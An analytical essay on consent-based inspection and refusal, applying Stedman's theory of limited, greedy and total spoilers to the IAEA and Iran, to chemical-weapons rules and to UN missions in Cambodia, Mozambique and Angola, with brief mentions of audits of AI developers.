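# When the inspected party refuses: consent-based inspection and actors with unlimited goals

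## Inspection by consent, refusal, and three kinds of spoiler

An inspection is a check by an outside body on whether a party keeps a promise or follows a rule. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count and seal uranium, UN observers in a civil war visit the camps where soldiers are supposed to hand in their weapons, and outside auditors examine artificial intelligence (AI) companies' models. In most such cases, the inspected party controls the site and employs the people who know where things are. A consent-based inspection can go ahead only if that party grants access, whether or not it has a legal duty to do so.

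A party can refuse inspection by keeping inspectors out, delaying them, narrowing what they may see, or leaving the agreement that requires it to admit them. None of these acts by itself shows what the party wants. A government may keep inspectors out because it fears that a rival will learn where its defenses are, because it hopes for a better deal in return for admitting them, or because it is building what they are looking for. The sensible response probably differs in each case, so the party's aims matter as much as the refusal.

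### What "consent" can mean

Consent covers three acts that can happen years apart: joining an agreement, accepting a legal duty to give access, and admitting inspectors on the day. Iran's history illustrates all three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), Iran ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them, in 1970. It did not conclude the safeguards agreement that the treaty calls for until 1974. That agreement requires a government to declare its whole inventory of certain nuclear materials and empowers the IAEA to look for diversion. The Jamaica Gleaner's *World News September 10 2026* (2026) reported the argument that Iran could not, for the moment, comply with any obligation to admit UN inspectors, because it was at war with the United States and Israel. Whatever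 its merits, that argument concerns only access on the day, and the duty Iran accepted in 1974 stayed in force.

Accepting a duty does not end the need for consent, either. The standard safeguards agreement gives inspectors a right to routine visits, some of them unannounced, but the state must accept each inspector the IAEA sends. If it objects to one, the agency must propose another, and only repeated objections go to the Board of Governors, the member states that supervise the agency. To look beyond the routine program, the agency must consult the state and get its agreement. If the two disagree, the Board can declare the matter urgent, but it can only call on the state to act. The Statute of the IAEA contains the same tension. It gives inspectors on the agency's own projects access "at all times to all places and data" and elsewhere requires the agency to observe the sovereign rights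 of states.

The rules for chemical weapons go further on paper. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives any member state the right to request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, but inspectors still need someone at the site to let them in. At the other extreme, an AI developer that invites auditors when no law or treaty requires it can withdraw the invitation without breaching any duty.

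### What an inspectorate can do about a refusal

An inspectorate has no troops, so its first response is to report. Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the problem at once, and must inform all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted six cases of non-compliance up to that year. In practice, reporting can be delayed. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, but the finding went to the Security Council only through a separate resolution in September 2026 (The Express Tribune, 2026).

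Other states can keep watch without consent, using satellites and signals intelligence (their "national technical means"). The agency can cut off assistance, ask for materials and equipment back and, by a two-thirds vote of its General Conference, suspend a persistent violator's rights of membership. Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out comparable steps, though according to The Trench, a disarmament website, no member had invoked them in the 24 years before Syria's case came up in April 2021. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later recommended that states block transfers to Syria of certain precursor chemicals and of equipment with both civilian and military uses (OPCW, 2023).

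A stronger body can also impose binding restrictions and sanctions. In 2025 the Security Council reimposed six earlier resolutions on Iran, which Britain, France, Germany and the United States cited to the IAEA's Board in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025). Finally, other states can use force, which is not among the Statute's remedies. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the June 2025 finding, and the United States followed. Many of these remedies have already been proposed for AI. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, part of a draft treaty on superintelligence (AI that would far surpass human abilities), likens its remedies, including sanctions, to those of Article XII.

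What the menu lacks is any guidance on which remedy suits which refuser.

### Limited, greedy and total

The political scientist Stephen John Stedman developed a theory of spoilers in civil wars. He published it as a journal article, *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997), and again under the same title in a volume of the US National Research Council. Stedman (2000) defined spoilers as leaders and parties who believe that an emerging peace threatens their power, world view and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. Spoilers exist only once at least two warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a pact or signed an agreement. When spoilers succeeded in Angola in 1992 and in Rwanda in 1994, far more people died than in the fighting that the agreements had been meant to end.

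He was arguing against two simpler views. The first holds that parties break agreements only because they fear their enemies will destroy them once they disarm, so outside guarantees are the solution. The second holds that everyone in a civil war wants total power. Against the second, he pointed to parties that had accepted and lived with compromise in places such as El Salvador and South Africa, and asked whether a losing side would rather surrender to Abraham Lincoln or to Hafez al-Assad. Applied to inspections, the first view implies that the right guarantees would end every refusal, and the second implies that offering anything is pointless.

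The typology sorts spoilers mainly by their goals and then by how committed they are to them. A limited spoiler wants something bounded, such as redress of a grievance, a share of power or basic security for its followers. Bounded goals can still be non-negotiable, and a party may sacrifice heavily for them, so fierce resistance is poor evidence of unlimited aims. A total spoiler pursues complete power and exclusive recognition of its authority, sees the world in all-or-nothing terms, does not change its goals, and signs agreements only as a tactic. A greedy spoiler falls between the two, and its goals expand or contract depending on the losses and risks it expects. It may start with modest goals and expand them when it meets no penalty, or start with total goals and reduce them when others penalize it.

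Whether a spoiler is inside or outside the agreement also matters. An outside spoiler has stayed out of the agreement or been shut out of it, and it tends to attack openly, assassinating moderates and staging massacres when talks make progress. An inside spoiler signs, signals that it will carry out the deal, and then fails to meet key obligations. The standard example is the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, who signed a peace accord in 1991 and then refused to demobilize. Inside spoilers work by stealth. In Stedman's account, they need to comply enough to convince others of their goodwill, but not so much that they weaken their capacity to attack. This part of the theory is the closest to an inspector's daily problem, because a hesitant but honest party would also cooperate only partially.

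Whether a spoiler can change type depends on whether its leader or its followers drive its behavior. If the leader does, a new leader can bring a new type. Stedman credits the settlement of Zimbabwe's war partly to Abel Muzorewa replacing Ian Smith as head of the government. If the followers do, replacing the leader solves little, and the 1997 article rules out a change of type. A leader may even want to honor an agreement but hold back for fear of his own side, which is one reading of Rwanda's president in 1994. An outsider who watches only the leader could easily mistake that fear for bad faith.

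### Which strategy for which spoiler

In the theory, custodians are responsible for handling spoilers. Custodians are the outside bodies or groups of states that oversee an agreement. Stedman found that in the 1990s they relied on three broad strategies, which he ordered from conciliation to coercion, and that they often combined them.

Inducement means meeting some of the spoiler's demands to win its cooperation. The spoiler may say it is afraid and ask for protection, say it has been treated unfairly and ask for a larger share, or ask for recognition as a matter of justice. The custodian has to judge whether the plea is genuine. Custodians used inducement so often, without asking whether it suited the spoiler, that he called it a "default mode".

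Socialization means setting norms of behavior, such as the rules of electoral competition or respect for human rights, and judging both the spoiler's demands and its conduct by them. The custodian ties rewards and penalties to those norms and keeps trying to persuade either leaders directly or citizens, who may then pressure their leaders.

Coercion means punishing the spoiler or reducing its capacity to do harm. A custodian can issue threats and demands, as NATO did with its air strikes on the Bosnian Serbs in 1995, or try to defeat the spoiler by force. More often, custodians have used the departing train strategy or the withdrawal strategy. In the first, the custodian declares the spoiler's demands illegitimate and goes ahead without it by a fixed date, usually an election date, while protecting the parties that cooperate. In the second, it threatens to end its own involvement unless the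 parties comply. Stedman set demanding conditions for withdrawal. The target must see the custodian's departure as a punishment, the custodian must credibly seem indifferent to whether the war ends, and all the parties must be limited spoilers who want the settlement to succeed and share the blame equally for its troubles.

Inducement suits a limited spoiler if the other parties can accept its demands. If they can't, the custodian may have to use socialization or coercion, though a limited spoiler may answer force with more violence. A greedy spoiler needs long-term socialization. Concessions alone encourage it to demand more, so the custodian has to separate its legitimate demands from the rest and may have to penalize it. Pure coercion is also a mistake, because even a greedy party has real security needs that only inducements can meet. With a total spoiler, the custodian can either defeat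 it by force or continue the peace process without it, the "departing train" strategy. Since few custodians will fight, Stedman recommended the second in practice, with the custodian cutting off the spoiler's money and weapons and moving its peacekeepers to protect those who stayed in the process.

He argues that every other strategy fails because a total spoiler's goals do not change. No concession short of complete power satisfies it, and whatever it receives along the way makes it stronger. Socialization fails for the same reason, since it uses rewards and persuasion to change what a party wants, and the rewards again strengthen the spoiler. Threats depend on a party weighing costs, to which a total spoiler is largely insensitive. It will call the bluff, and if the custodian then fails to follow through, the spoiler gains a reputation for having faced down the outside world. Threatening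 to withdraw is counterproductive because the spoiler wants the custodian to leave.

Diagnosis therefore matters a great deal, but the evidence is usually ambiguous. A signatory that stalls may be afraid to put its security in an adversary's hands, may be holding out for a better bargain, or may have signed only to gain time. Stedman thought that custodians made the ambiguity worse, because mediators who have invested in an agreement look for signs that everyone still wants it, and states with old ties to a spoiler tend to believe its version of events. He was especially critical of the UN's attachment to neutrality, impartiality and consent, which he thought led it to respond to violations by trying to restore consent when it should have challenged them. No easy reform would answer this criticism, since the UN cannot carry out inspections without consent.

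### How far the theory reaches

The evidence for this is thin, and Stedman was fairly open about it. He studied five cases in four countries, all from the 1990s with the UN as the main custodian. He classed two spoilers as total (the Khmer Rouge and the Rwandan extremists who organized the genocide), two as greedy (UNITA in Angola and the governing party in Cambodia) and one as limited (RENAMO in Mozambique). The cases were not independent, since some UN staff worked on more than one and some spoilers probably drew lessons from others. He counted a case as a success if the spoiler ended up weaker relative to its opponents, which is a narrower test than lasting peace.

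The cases leave large gaps in the evidence for the pairing rule. The claim that inducement works on limited spoilers rests on RENAMO alone. In none of the five cases was inducement or socialization the main strategy against a total spoiler, and none involved coercive diplomacy or force. The argument that concessions, norms and threats must all fail against a total spoiler is therefore mostly a deduction from the definition. It may well be right, but applying it depends on the custodian's ability to tell in advance that a party's goals are fixed, which Stedman's theory treats as the hardest judgment to make. Stedman called the findings provisional at the outset and "robust" in the conclusion; "provisional" seems more accurate. He also conceded that attributing permanent traits to leaders raises the question of how much of their behavior comes from personality and how much from the situation.

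The spoiler concept applies to inspected states and companies only by analogy. The original definition requires violence and an existing peace agreement, but a government that turns inspectors away at an airport has used no violence, and a company that cancels a voluntary audit may not even have broken an agreement. Here, a "spoiler" is a party that undermines an inspection arrangement, and the three types are hypotheses about why it does so, to be tested against each case.

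Some parts of the spoiler framework apply easily to inspections. Suspending a state's membership rights has the same weakness as the withdrawal strategy, because it hurts only a state that values membership. The departing train strategy is harder to apply, because an election can go ahead without one faction but a reactor cannot be inspected without the cooperation of whoever controls it. The nearest equivalent is probably for the remaining members to continue the treaty among themselves, deny the refuser supplies and watch it from outside. This protects the others but does not reveal what is inside the building. Cambodia in 1992 is the natural place to start, because the Khmer Rouge were a spoiler in the original sense and refused access to UN monitors.

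## Cambodia, 1992–93: the Khmer Rouge bar UN monitors

The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia from 1975 until Vietnam invaded and overthrew it in 1979, and was responsible for the deaths of nearly two million people. It survived as a guerrilla army and fought the new government in Phnom Penh alongside two other factions, the royalist party FUNCINPEC and the Khmer People's National Liberation Front. On October 23, 1991, the three factions and the State of Cambodia (the Phnom Penh government, led by Hun Sen) signed the Paris Peace Accords. Foreign patrons had pushed the four parties into the deal, and Stedman adds that the parties did not trust one another or the governments that had brokered it.

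Much of the UN's job under the accords was inspection. The UN Transitional Authority in Cambodia (UNTAC), which began work on March 15, 1992, had to check that foreign troops had left and stayed out. Every faction's soldiers would then report to assembly areas, move into UN-run camps and hand over their weapons, and 70 percent of them would return to civilian life. UN battalions would patrol the countryside for any soldiers or weapons that had not turned up, and elections would follow in the spring of 1993. Stam (2023), in *The imperative of success*, a history of the mission drawn largely from UN and diplomatic archives, stresses that the plan relied heavily on every faction's cooperation. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN Secretary-General, had made cooperation and freedom of movement conditions of the plan, but Stam thinks neither existed when Boutros-Ghali published it.

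### From partial access to open refusal

For six months the Khmer Rouge cooperated enough to keep outsiders arguing about its intentions. It sat on the Supreme National Council, the transitional body that included all four factions, and let some UN civilians into its areas. But it also broke the cease-fire often, boycotted joint military meetings and, in February 1992, attacked a UN helicopter and wounded a peacekeeper. It restricted the few military observers it admitted so tightly that they could see very little, and one account that Stedman quotes compares them to hostages.

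Some of the Khmer Rouge's noncompliance had innocent explanations. When Khieu Samphan, its public representative, tried to open an office in Phnom Penh, rioters instigated by the State of Cambodia attacked him. Prince Norodom Sihanouk then proposed a coalition that would have isolated the Khmer Rouge, in breach of the accords. Some observers concluded that the Khmer Rouge's enemies had frightened it out of complying, others distinguished a moderate wing from a hardline one, and a third group thought it had signed the accords only for tactical reasons.

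On May 30, 1992, UNTAC's head, Yasushi Akashi, and its force commander, the Australian general John Sanderson, drove with an armed convoy toward the Khmer Rouge stronghold of Pailin, near the Thai border. Khmer Rouge soldiers had blocked the road with a bamboo pole and refused to lift it, and Akashi turned back. In June, when disarmament was due to begin, the Khmer Rouge declined to take part. Akashi called this "a clear breach of the peace agreement," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rebels Disrupt Cambodia Peace, U.N. Aide Says*, and announced that he would start disarming the other factions anyway.

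### The argument over forcing entry

General Michel Loridon, Sanderson's French deputy, wanted UNTAC to go in. He believed that a show of strength would make the Khmer Rouge comply and teach the other factions that the UN enforced agreements, and that the UN would lose credibility with all of them if it backed down. He also thought the accords gave UNTAC the authority it needed, without a new mandate under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers enforcement. Human rights groups and some of Akashi's staff agreed with him. The head of UNTAC's human rights component asked what use thousands of soldiers and police were if "one bamboo pole can stop us."

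Sanderson saw no difference between threatening the Khmer Rouge with force and going to war with it, and he thought that UNTAC's troops, who had come to supervise a peace, would fight a war badly. Akashi expected the countries that had sent them to object. Both men feared that using force would break up the Core Group of permanent Security Council members and regional states that backed the accords, and that the mission would collapse without the group. Force would also end the negotiations, and Sanderson still believed that the Khmer Rouge had moderates to negotiate with. Akashi also worried that weakening the Khmer Rouge might tempt the State of Cambodia government to try for outright victory, since the two smaller parties drew some of their power from the Khmer Rouge as a counterweight to that government.

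These reasons come from Stedman's account, which the archives complicate. Stam shows that after Pailin, Akashi wanted much more pressure than UN headquarters did, and that Boutros-Ghali and Marrack Goulding, the head of peacekeeping, kept telling him to be patient. Akashi's advisers suggested testing whether the Khmer Rouge really meant to fight by having a company of French and Indonesian paratroopers help Dutch marines deploy to Pailin. Akashi's deputy liked the idea, but UNTAC never tried it, so Loridon's central claim remains a guess. Stam also disputes the claim that no contributing country would accept the danger, because Malaysia offered a second battalion and volunteered its troops for the Pailin area. But Malaysia's defense minister made the offer on the assumption that the Khmer Rouge would not fire on fellow Southeast Asians, so it is little evidence of what he would have done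 if they had.

### Could anyone have met the demands?

The Khmer Rouge refused to disarm, saying that Vietnamese forces were still in Cambodia and that UNTAC had not taken control of the State of Cambodia's administration. One would expect a limited spoiler to express such fears of an old enemy and a rival's police, so the complaints deserved checking.

UNTAC had already tried to answer the Khmer Rouge's complaint about Vietnam by giving priority to checkpoints along the Vietnamese border. Akashi then found that by "foreign forces" the Khmer Rouge meant all foreigners, including ethnic Vietnamese civilians who lived in Cambodia. He could not meet that demand without violating those civilians' rights. In August he also overruled a Khmer Rouge proposal to restrict voting by Vietnamese settlers, as The Phnom Penh Post reported. The Khmer Rouge also wanted UNTAC to dismantle the government's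 administrative structures altogether. UNTAC had nobody to replace them with, and Akashi expected chaos, which would have suited the Khmer Rouge.

Diplomats sought a compromise. Khieu Samphan rejected the proposals they drafted at a conference in Tokyo in June and asked instead for commissions of all four factions inside every part of the government's administration. In August, Thai and Japanese officials suggested a committee within the Supreme National Council where the factions could air their disagreements. Khieu Samphan replied with another plan for commissions, this time covering the administrations and police of all the parties. Stam notes that this was much less radical than the earlier demand to dismantle the government, though the two sides still could not agree.

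The Malaysian offer was a clearer test. Thai officials had suggested that the Khmer Rouge objected to the Dutch marines assigned to Pailin and would accept Southeast Asian soldiers instead. Sanderson was suspicious, partly because strangers had met Dutch officers in a bar, put gemstones on the table and asked them to go easy on disarmament. When the Dutch commander refused, they told him they would have his battalion replaced. Akashi asked Khieu Samphan whether a change of troops would help. Khieu Samphan answered that the troops' nationality did not matter because his side's demands would stay the same.

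By July Akashi had concluded that the Khmer Rouge was using the peace process to gain what it had failed to win on the battlefield or in Paris. He wrote this to Boutros-Ghali, adding that each concession had only led it to ask for more. Boutros-Ghali disagreed and saw "a certain legitimacy" in some of the complaints. Without telling Akashi, he opened a secret channel to Khieu Samphan, through which his envoy discussed forming a government of national reconciliation at once, before any election. Even these talks produced no agreement.

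Historians still disagree about why the Khmer Rouge pulled out. Sorpong Peou and David Roberts have argued that it seemed ready to disarm and withdrew because UNTAC neglected its security. Stam replies that they repeat the UN leadership's mistake of believing what the Khmer Rouge said over what it did. Stam's view is more convincing, given how many offers Khieu Samphan turned down. But UNTAC never established real control over the State of Cambodia, as Stedman concedes, so nobody found out how the Khmer Rouge would have responded if it had. Akashi himself may not have thought that the Khmer Rouge's goals were fixed. In late July he predicted that if UNTAC cut off its income, the Khmer Rouge might "change their tune in two months or so" and let the UN in. A total spoiler, as Stedman classes the Khmer Rouge, would not respond that way, though a greedy one would.

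### The departing train, step by step

UNTAC went ahead without the Khmer Rouge, and Stedman treats the case as the prototype of the "departing train" strategy. The strategy began with a judgment that the Khmer Rouge's demands were illegitimate. The Supreme National Council ruled against the demands, and in September 1992 Australia's foreign ministry argued in a policy paper that they went beyond the terms of the accords. That paper became the basis of the international response.

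The strategy also needed the continued support of China, the Khmer Rouge's former patron, and Thailand, its main trading partner. Stedman presents this as a success of coalition-building, but Stam's diplomatic cables show much more friction. In June France and Russia wanted sanctions, the United States and Britain doubted that they would work, and China's ambassador advised dialogue. China would not let the Security Council name the Khmer Rouge, so Resolution 766, adopted in July, deplored the conduct of "one of the parties". It also reserved reconstruction aid for those who cooperated, but the Khmer Rouge had never applied for any. Still, China and Thailand later accepted a nonbinding resolution on economic sanctions, and both openly backed the election as it approached. That was probably enough for the departing train strategy, which required them to support the vote but not to punish anyone.

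UNTAC had to hold the election by May 1993, before the summer rains made it impossible, and Boutros-Ghali had told the Security Council that the timetable was "a major political imperative." Because the date was fixed, the Khmer Rouge could no longer hold up the political settlement by stalling, though stalling still protected its army.

Sanderson, who had opposed forcing his way in, then reorganized his force to protect the election. He redeployed his battalions to contain Khmer Rouge attacks and used soldiers from the other three factions to help with security, which stretched the UN's usual idea of neutrality. He said the troops were there to protect the election from anyone who threatened it, not to act against the Khmer Rouge as such. In December, over the objections of UN headquarters, UNTAC set up its own radio station to explain the secret ballot and counter Khmer Rouge propaganda.

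Economic pressure was the weakest part of the UN's response. The Khmer Rouge had held the ruby and sapphire fields around Pailin since 1989. Its mining and logging contracts with Thai companies were worth an estimated $1 billion in total, and it earned millions of dollars a month. France proposed that UNTAC take over the main border crossings in Khmer Rouge territory. The accords already provided for checkpoints, but UNTAC had opened only six of the twelve planned for the Thai border, because the other six lay in areas it could not enter. Thailand's foreign minister promised to let UN troops approach from the Thai side. Akashi intended to have the Supreme National Council ban log and gem exports, and asked Sanderson for a plan to man the crossings.

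Sanderson's staff gave him reasons why the policy could not work, including too few troops, difficult terrain, the risk that clashes would spread, and the Thai army's ties to the Khmer Rouge. According to Stam, Sanderson never carried it out because he feared provoking the Khmer Rouge. He may have been right about the danger. But the pressure meant to end the Khmer Rouge's refusal required access to the territory they had closed to monitors, so the refusal blocked the pressure too.

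Throughout, Akashi left the Khmer Rouge a way to rejoin the peace process. He did not want to turn its followers into a "permanent disgruntled minority," and he hoped that keeping this option open would make the organization less likely to attack UN staff across the country. He last met Khieu Samphan in January 1993, according to The Cambodia Daily, and later wondered whether Samphan had ever had the authority to negotiate.

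### The vote and the decline of the Khmer Rouge

The election nearly ran into serious trouble. A series of Khmer Rouge attacks that spring, including an assault on Siem Reap on April 3, killed two UN civilian police officers and injured 16 other peacekeepers (Barrington 1993, *KR Open Bloody Anti-Poll Campaign*). On May 18, days before the vote, Akashi told his staff that the Khmer Rouge had grown by at least half and had new weapons and more extreme commanders (Brunnstrom 1993, *UN warns of Khmer Rouge threat*). Shelling closed several polling sites near Khmer Rouge territory, but voters there still walked or traveled as far as 10 kilometers to vote (The Phnom Penh Post, *Mobile polls open up-country*). Almost 90 percent of the electorate turned out (Inquirer News, *Mission impossible*). The Khmer Rouge never launched a full offensive against the election. UNTAC's preparations may have deterred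 it, but it may also have had its own reasons for holding back.

FUNCINPEC won, and a coalition government took office. According to the journalist Shinichi Asabe, the new National Assembly outlawed the Khmer Rouge in July 1994, and the Khmer Rouge declared a rival government within days. He also reports that fighting continued in the northwest. The Khmer Rouge split in 1996, and in June 1997 soldiers who wanted to end the war deposed its leader, Pol Pot.

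Stedman thinks this decline vindicates the strategy. He has a case if success is measured, as he measures it, by the spoiler's strength relative to its opponents. But the decline came three years after UNTAC left, and by Akashi's own estimate the Khmer Rouge had gained strength while the strategy was in use. The strategy probably helped by leaving the Khmer Rouge outside a government that other states recognized, but the war that followed and the Khmer Rouge's internal quarrels surely contributed too. Stam argues that Akashi wanted to pressure the Khmer Rouge, but that Sanderson and the Australian government blocked him and pushed to exclude it instead. If so, UNTAC adopted the departing train strategy partly because its leaders had failed to agree on anything tougher, which makes it less impressive as planning but doesn't change the result.

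### The price of depending on the government

UNTAC could hold an election without the Khmer Rouge, but it needed the State of Cambodia, which ran most of the administration and the police. The accords gave UNTAC wide powers over the government's offices, including the power to replace or reassign officials. UNTAC's dependence on the government influenced Akashi's decision not to use that power, and he relied mostly on supervision and codes of conduct. Officials ignored or sabotaged UNTAC's directives. In February 1993 Gérald Porcell, who headed UNTAC's civil administration, resigned, saying that UNTAC lacked the political will to apply the accords.

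Meanwhile, the State of Cambodia's police were beating and murdering members of the opposition. UNTAC set up a special prosecutor's office, but its leaders came to fear that prosecutions would destroy their working relationship with the government, and the office achieved little. China and the Southeast Asian states also pressed UNTAC to confine its human rights work to education and training. Akashi later answered critics by saying that Hun Sen's party had been unhappy with how much the UN did about human rights. It probably was, but a party in its position could be expected to say so.

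After losing the election, Hun Sen's party claimed fraud, some of its officials declared that part of the country had seceded, and rioters threatened UN staff. Fearing civil war, the UN accepted a power-sharing deal, mediated by Sihanouk, that gave the losers more power and cabinet posts than their share of the vote justified. Akashi defended the deal as a practical way to combine FUNCINPEC's popularity with the old government's administrative experience. In July 1997 Hun Sen's forces attacked FUNCINPEC and drove its leader into exile.

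Stedman calls the State of Cambodia a greedy spoiler, which fits how it pushed harder as it found that doing so brought few consequences. Its fear of the Khmer Rouge was real, however, and gave it an excuse that UNTAC found hard to dismiss. Hun Sen had been unwilling to demobilize his whole army while the Khmer Rouge could hide men and weapons from the UN. Each side could use the other's bad behavior to excuse its own. Akashi also overestimated Hun Sen's weakness. He feared that Hun Sen barely controlled his own hardliners, while Akashi's staff thought Hun Sen was firmly in charge. Stedman argues that Akashi also overlooked how much the government needed UNTAC, since it wanted the election and the international recognition that would come with it. A custodian that has already lost one party will be nervous about losing another, and the remaining parties can exploit that.

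### Why UNTAC could go on without access

Early assessments of UNTAC were generous. In *UN peacekeeping missions*, Ledgerwood (1994), who had worked for UNTAC, judged it an overall success. Wang's study in *Managing Arms in Peace Processes* examines disarmament, which UNTAC had to abandon. Its foreword describes the mission as in some ways a failure that still achieved its main goal, the election. Both judgments are reasonable because they concern different parts of the agreement.

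The plan made everything else depend on disarmament, on the assumption that nobody could hold a fair vote among intact armies. UNTAC dropped disarmament and held the vote anyway. It could do so because the UN organized and ran this election itself, as Findlay (1995) emphasizes in *Cambodia*, whereas earlier missions had only monitored or supervised elections. The UN could register voters and count ballots wherever it had access, and one faction's boycott did not invalidate the result.

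UNTAC had no similar option for the weapons. Disarming the other factions did not verify the Khmer Rouge's disarmament, and it left those factions more vulnerable to an army that no one was inspecting. When Akashi announced in May 1993 that the Khmer Rouge had grown by half, he was giving an estimate, because his observers had never been free to count its forces.

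## Angola, Mozambique and Rwanda: rewards and threats of withdrawal

UNTAC could go on without the Khmer Rouge because it ran the Cambodian election itself. UN officials in Mozambique, Angola and Rwanda depended more on the parties they were monitoring, so they tried to change those parties' minds. In Mozambique they gave the rebel movement RENAMO money and recognition, and after two years of stalling RENAMO sent its soldiers home and accepted losing an election. In Angola the rebel movement UNITA rejected an election result and returned to war, and it fought on even though mediators kept offering it terms. In Rwanda the Security Council threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers, which put pressure on the president but also encouraged the extremists who were preparing a genocide.

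### Mozambique: paying for RENAMO's cooperation

Rhodesian intelligence officers created RENAMO in the 1970s to harass the government of newly independent Mozambique, and South Africa later took over as its sponsor. RENAMO's treatment of civilians earned it the nickname "Khmer Rouge of Africa". By 1992 the war had killed 800,000 people, according to Stedman. South African support had dwindled, and a drought had left RENAMO's soldiers short of food. That October its leader, Afonso Dhlakama, signed a peace agreement in Rome with President Joaquim Chissano, whose party, FRELIMO, had governed since independence. Under the agreement, soldiers on both sides would report to assembly areas, UN observers would count them and collect their weapons, and an election would follow within a year.

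RENAMO soon fell behind on its commitments. Its delegates walked out of the joint commissions that supervised the cease-fire, it held soldiers back from the assembly areas, and it restricted outsiders' movement in the territory it controlled. The Khmer Rouge had done much the same a year earlier, and anyone who judged RENAMO by its nickname would have expected the same outcome.

Aldo Ajello, the Italian who headed the UN mission in Mozambique, thought RENAMO's leaders were afraid of arriving in the capital with no offices, money or political experience to compete with a party that had all three. Dhlakama said bluntly in public that there could be no democracy without money. Donors set up a trust fund of about $15 million to help RENAMO become a political party. Recognition mattered too. Boutros-Ghali visited in October 1993 and met Dhlakama as well as Chissano, and during the visit the two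 sides settled a long quarrel over when their troops would assemble.

Ajello had also watched Angola go back to war after holding an election with two armies still in the field. He refused to repeat that in Mozambique, where the election was delayed by a year so that demobilization could come first. Donors paid former soldiers an allowance for eighteen months on top of their severance pay, so the rewards reached the ranks as well as the leaders. In 1994 soldiers of both armies rioted in the camps because they wanted to go home sooner, so Dhlakama would have struggled to keep a large force in reserve even if he had wanted to.

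Dhlakama responded to concessions by asking for more. He wanted houses, vehicles and further cash, and then the right to name governors in provinces where RENAMO was strong. Chissano let him name only advisers to the governors, and later refused to promise him a share of power before the vote. On the eve of the October 1994 election, Dhlakama alleged fraud and announced a boycott.

The leaders of neighboring states, who had met in Harare that week, had already warned Dhlakama that they would not tolerate a return to war. Ambassadors from the countries overseeing the agreement promised in writing to look into his complaints. He called off his boycott on the second day of voting, won about a third of the presidential vote, and led his party into parliament. The warning and the promise came so close together that nobody can say which changed his mind. In Stedman's interpretation, inducement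 worked because outsiders finally put a limit on it. That seems right, though Dhlakama may have been bluffing to win one last concession.

Disarmament in Mozambique was less complete than the political settlement. RENAMO kept hidden weapons and an armed guard for its leader, and UN teams had not visited every arms site on their list when the mission closed.

### Angola: terms for a party that had gone back to war

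Angola's government and UNITA signed the Bicesse Accords in May 1991, with Portugal, the United States and the Soviet Union as sponsors. The accords left most of the monitoring to joint teams of government and UNITA officers, who checked the cease-fire and the assembly of troops. A few hundred UN observers checked that the joint teams were doing their work. Margaret Anstee, who headed the UN mission, had neither the mandate nor the staff to verify disarmament directly. By the election in September 1992 neither army had finished demobilizing, and UNITA had released a much smaller share of its soldiers than the government had.

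President José Eduardo dos Santos won just under half the vote and UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, about 40 percent, which should have led to a runoff. Savimbi claimed fraud, pulled his generals out of the new joint army and began seizing towns. Anstee certified the election as generally free and fair. At the end of October, fighting broke out in Luanda, the capital, where government forces and armed civilians killed many UNITA members, including its vice president. UNITA soon controlled more than half the country. Stedman puts the number of deaths in the renewed war at about 300,000.

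Outsiders responded mostly by negotiating. Stedman gives Angola in 1992 as an example of inducement at its laxest, because mediators kept offering UNITA a place in the talks after it had returned to war. In early 1993 they held talks in Addis Ababa and Abidjan and proposed UNITA posts in the national and provincial governments, but Savimbi would not pull his troops out of the towns they had taken. For a year after the election, UNITA faced almost no penalty for its refusal except on the battlefield. The United States did not recognize the government in Luanda until May 1993, and the Security Council did not ban sales of arms and fuel to UNITA until September.

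The mediators had few rewards that addressed UNITA's fears. After the killings in Luanda, UNITA's leaders had good reason to want protection before they withdrew. They asked for UN troops to be in place first, but the UN would send troops only after a cease-fire. Because UNITA's leaders expected to be murdered in the capital, their response to offers of cabinet posts is weak evidence of whether rewards could have won them over.

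The next agreement, the Lusaka Protocol, was a better test. The two sides signed it in November 1994, after the government had won back much of the territory it had lost. The protocol gave UNITA ministries and governorships, the government later offered Savimbi a vice presidency, and the UN sent several thousand troops, which it had declined to do earlier. UNITA sent tens of thousands of people to the assembly camps, but many were not its real soldiers, and the weapons they handed in were often poor. In March 1998 UNITA announced that it had fully demilitarized, and the government legalized it as a political party within days. But UNITA had kept a substantial army, and full-scale war resumed that December.

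UNITA behaved as Stedman's inside spoilers do. The monitors in the camps could count only the people and rifles that UNITA chose to bring there.

### Who else is paying

Inducement requires that the other parties can live with the spoiler's demands, and Stedman's comparison of these cases adds several other conditions. Outsiders must agree on which demands are legitimate, so that the spoiler cannot go from one donor to the next for a better offer, and at some point they must refuse further demands. Most importantly, the custodian should be the only source of the rewards the spoiler wants.

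RENAMO came close to that. It had extorted money from companies that wanted their railways and plantations left alone, but its foreign patron was leaving and it controlled nothing it could sell on a large scale. If Dhlakama rejected the trust fund, he would have no comparable income. UNITA, however, held the diamond fields of northeastern Angola. Global Witness, a campaign group that investigates the trade in natural resources, estimated in 1998 that UNITA had earned $3.7 billion from diamonds since 1992. A fund on the Mozambican scale would have been trivial by comparison, and the offer of government posts came with a demand to give up the mines. E-International Relations' *Economic Opportunity Model in the Angolan Civil War* argues that after the Cold War the rebels' aim shifted from political power to the resources themselves. If so, mediators were offering UNITA political power when it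 wanted that less and less.

A foreign patron can supply the same independence. Ogutcu Fu argues in *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements* that states that intervened in a civil war keep influencing their wartime ally's decisions after the agreement. South Africa's retreat from Mozambique therefore probably helped Ajello as much as the trust fund did. Savimbi, by contrast, could still move diamonds and weapons through Zaire, whose ruler, Mobutu Sese Seko, had long supported him.

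The condition applies to inspections with little change. A government offered aid or trade in return for admitting inspectors will compare the offer with its existing income and the support it expects from allies. The offer secures less access from a state with oil revenue or a powerful ally, even if that state's aims are modest. A failed inducement is therefore weak evidence that the refuser's aims are unlimited, since the refuser may simply have had other money or support.

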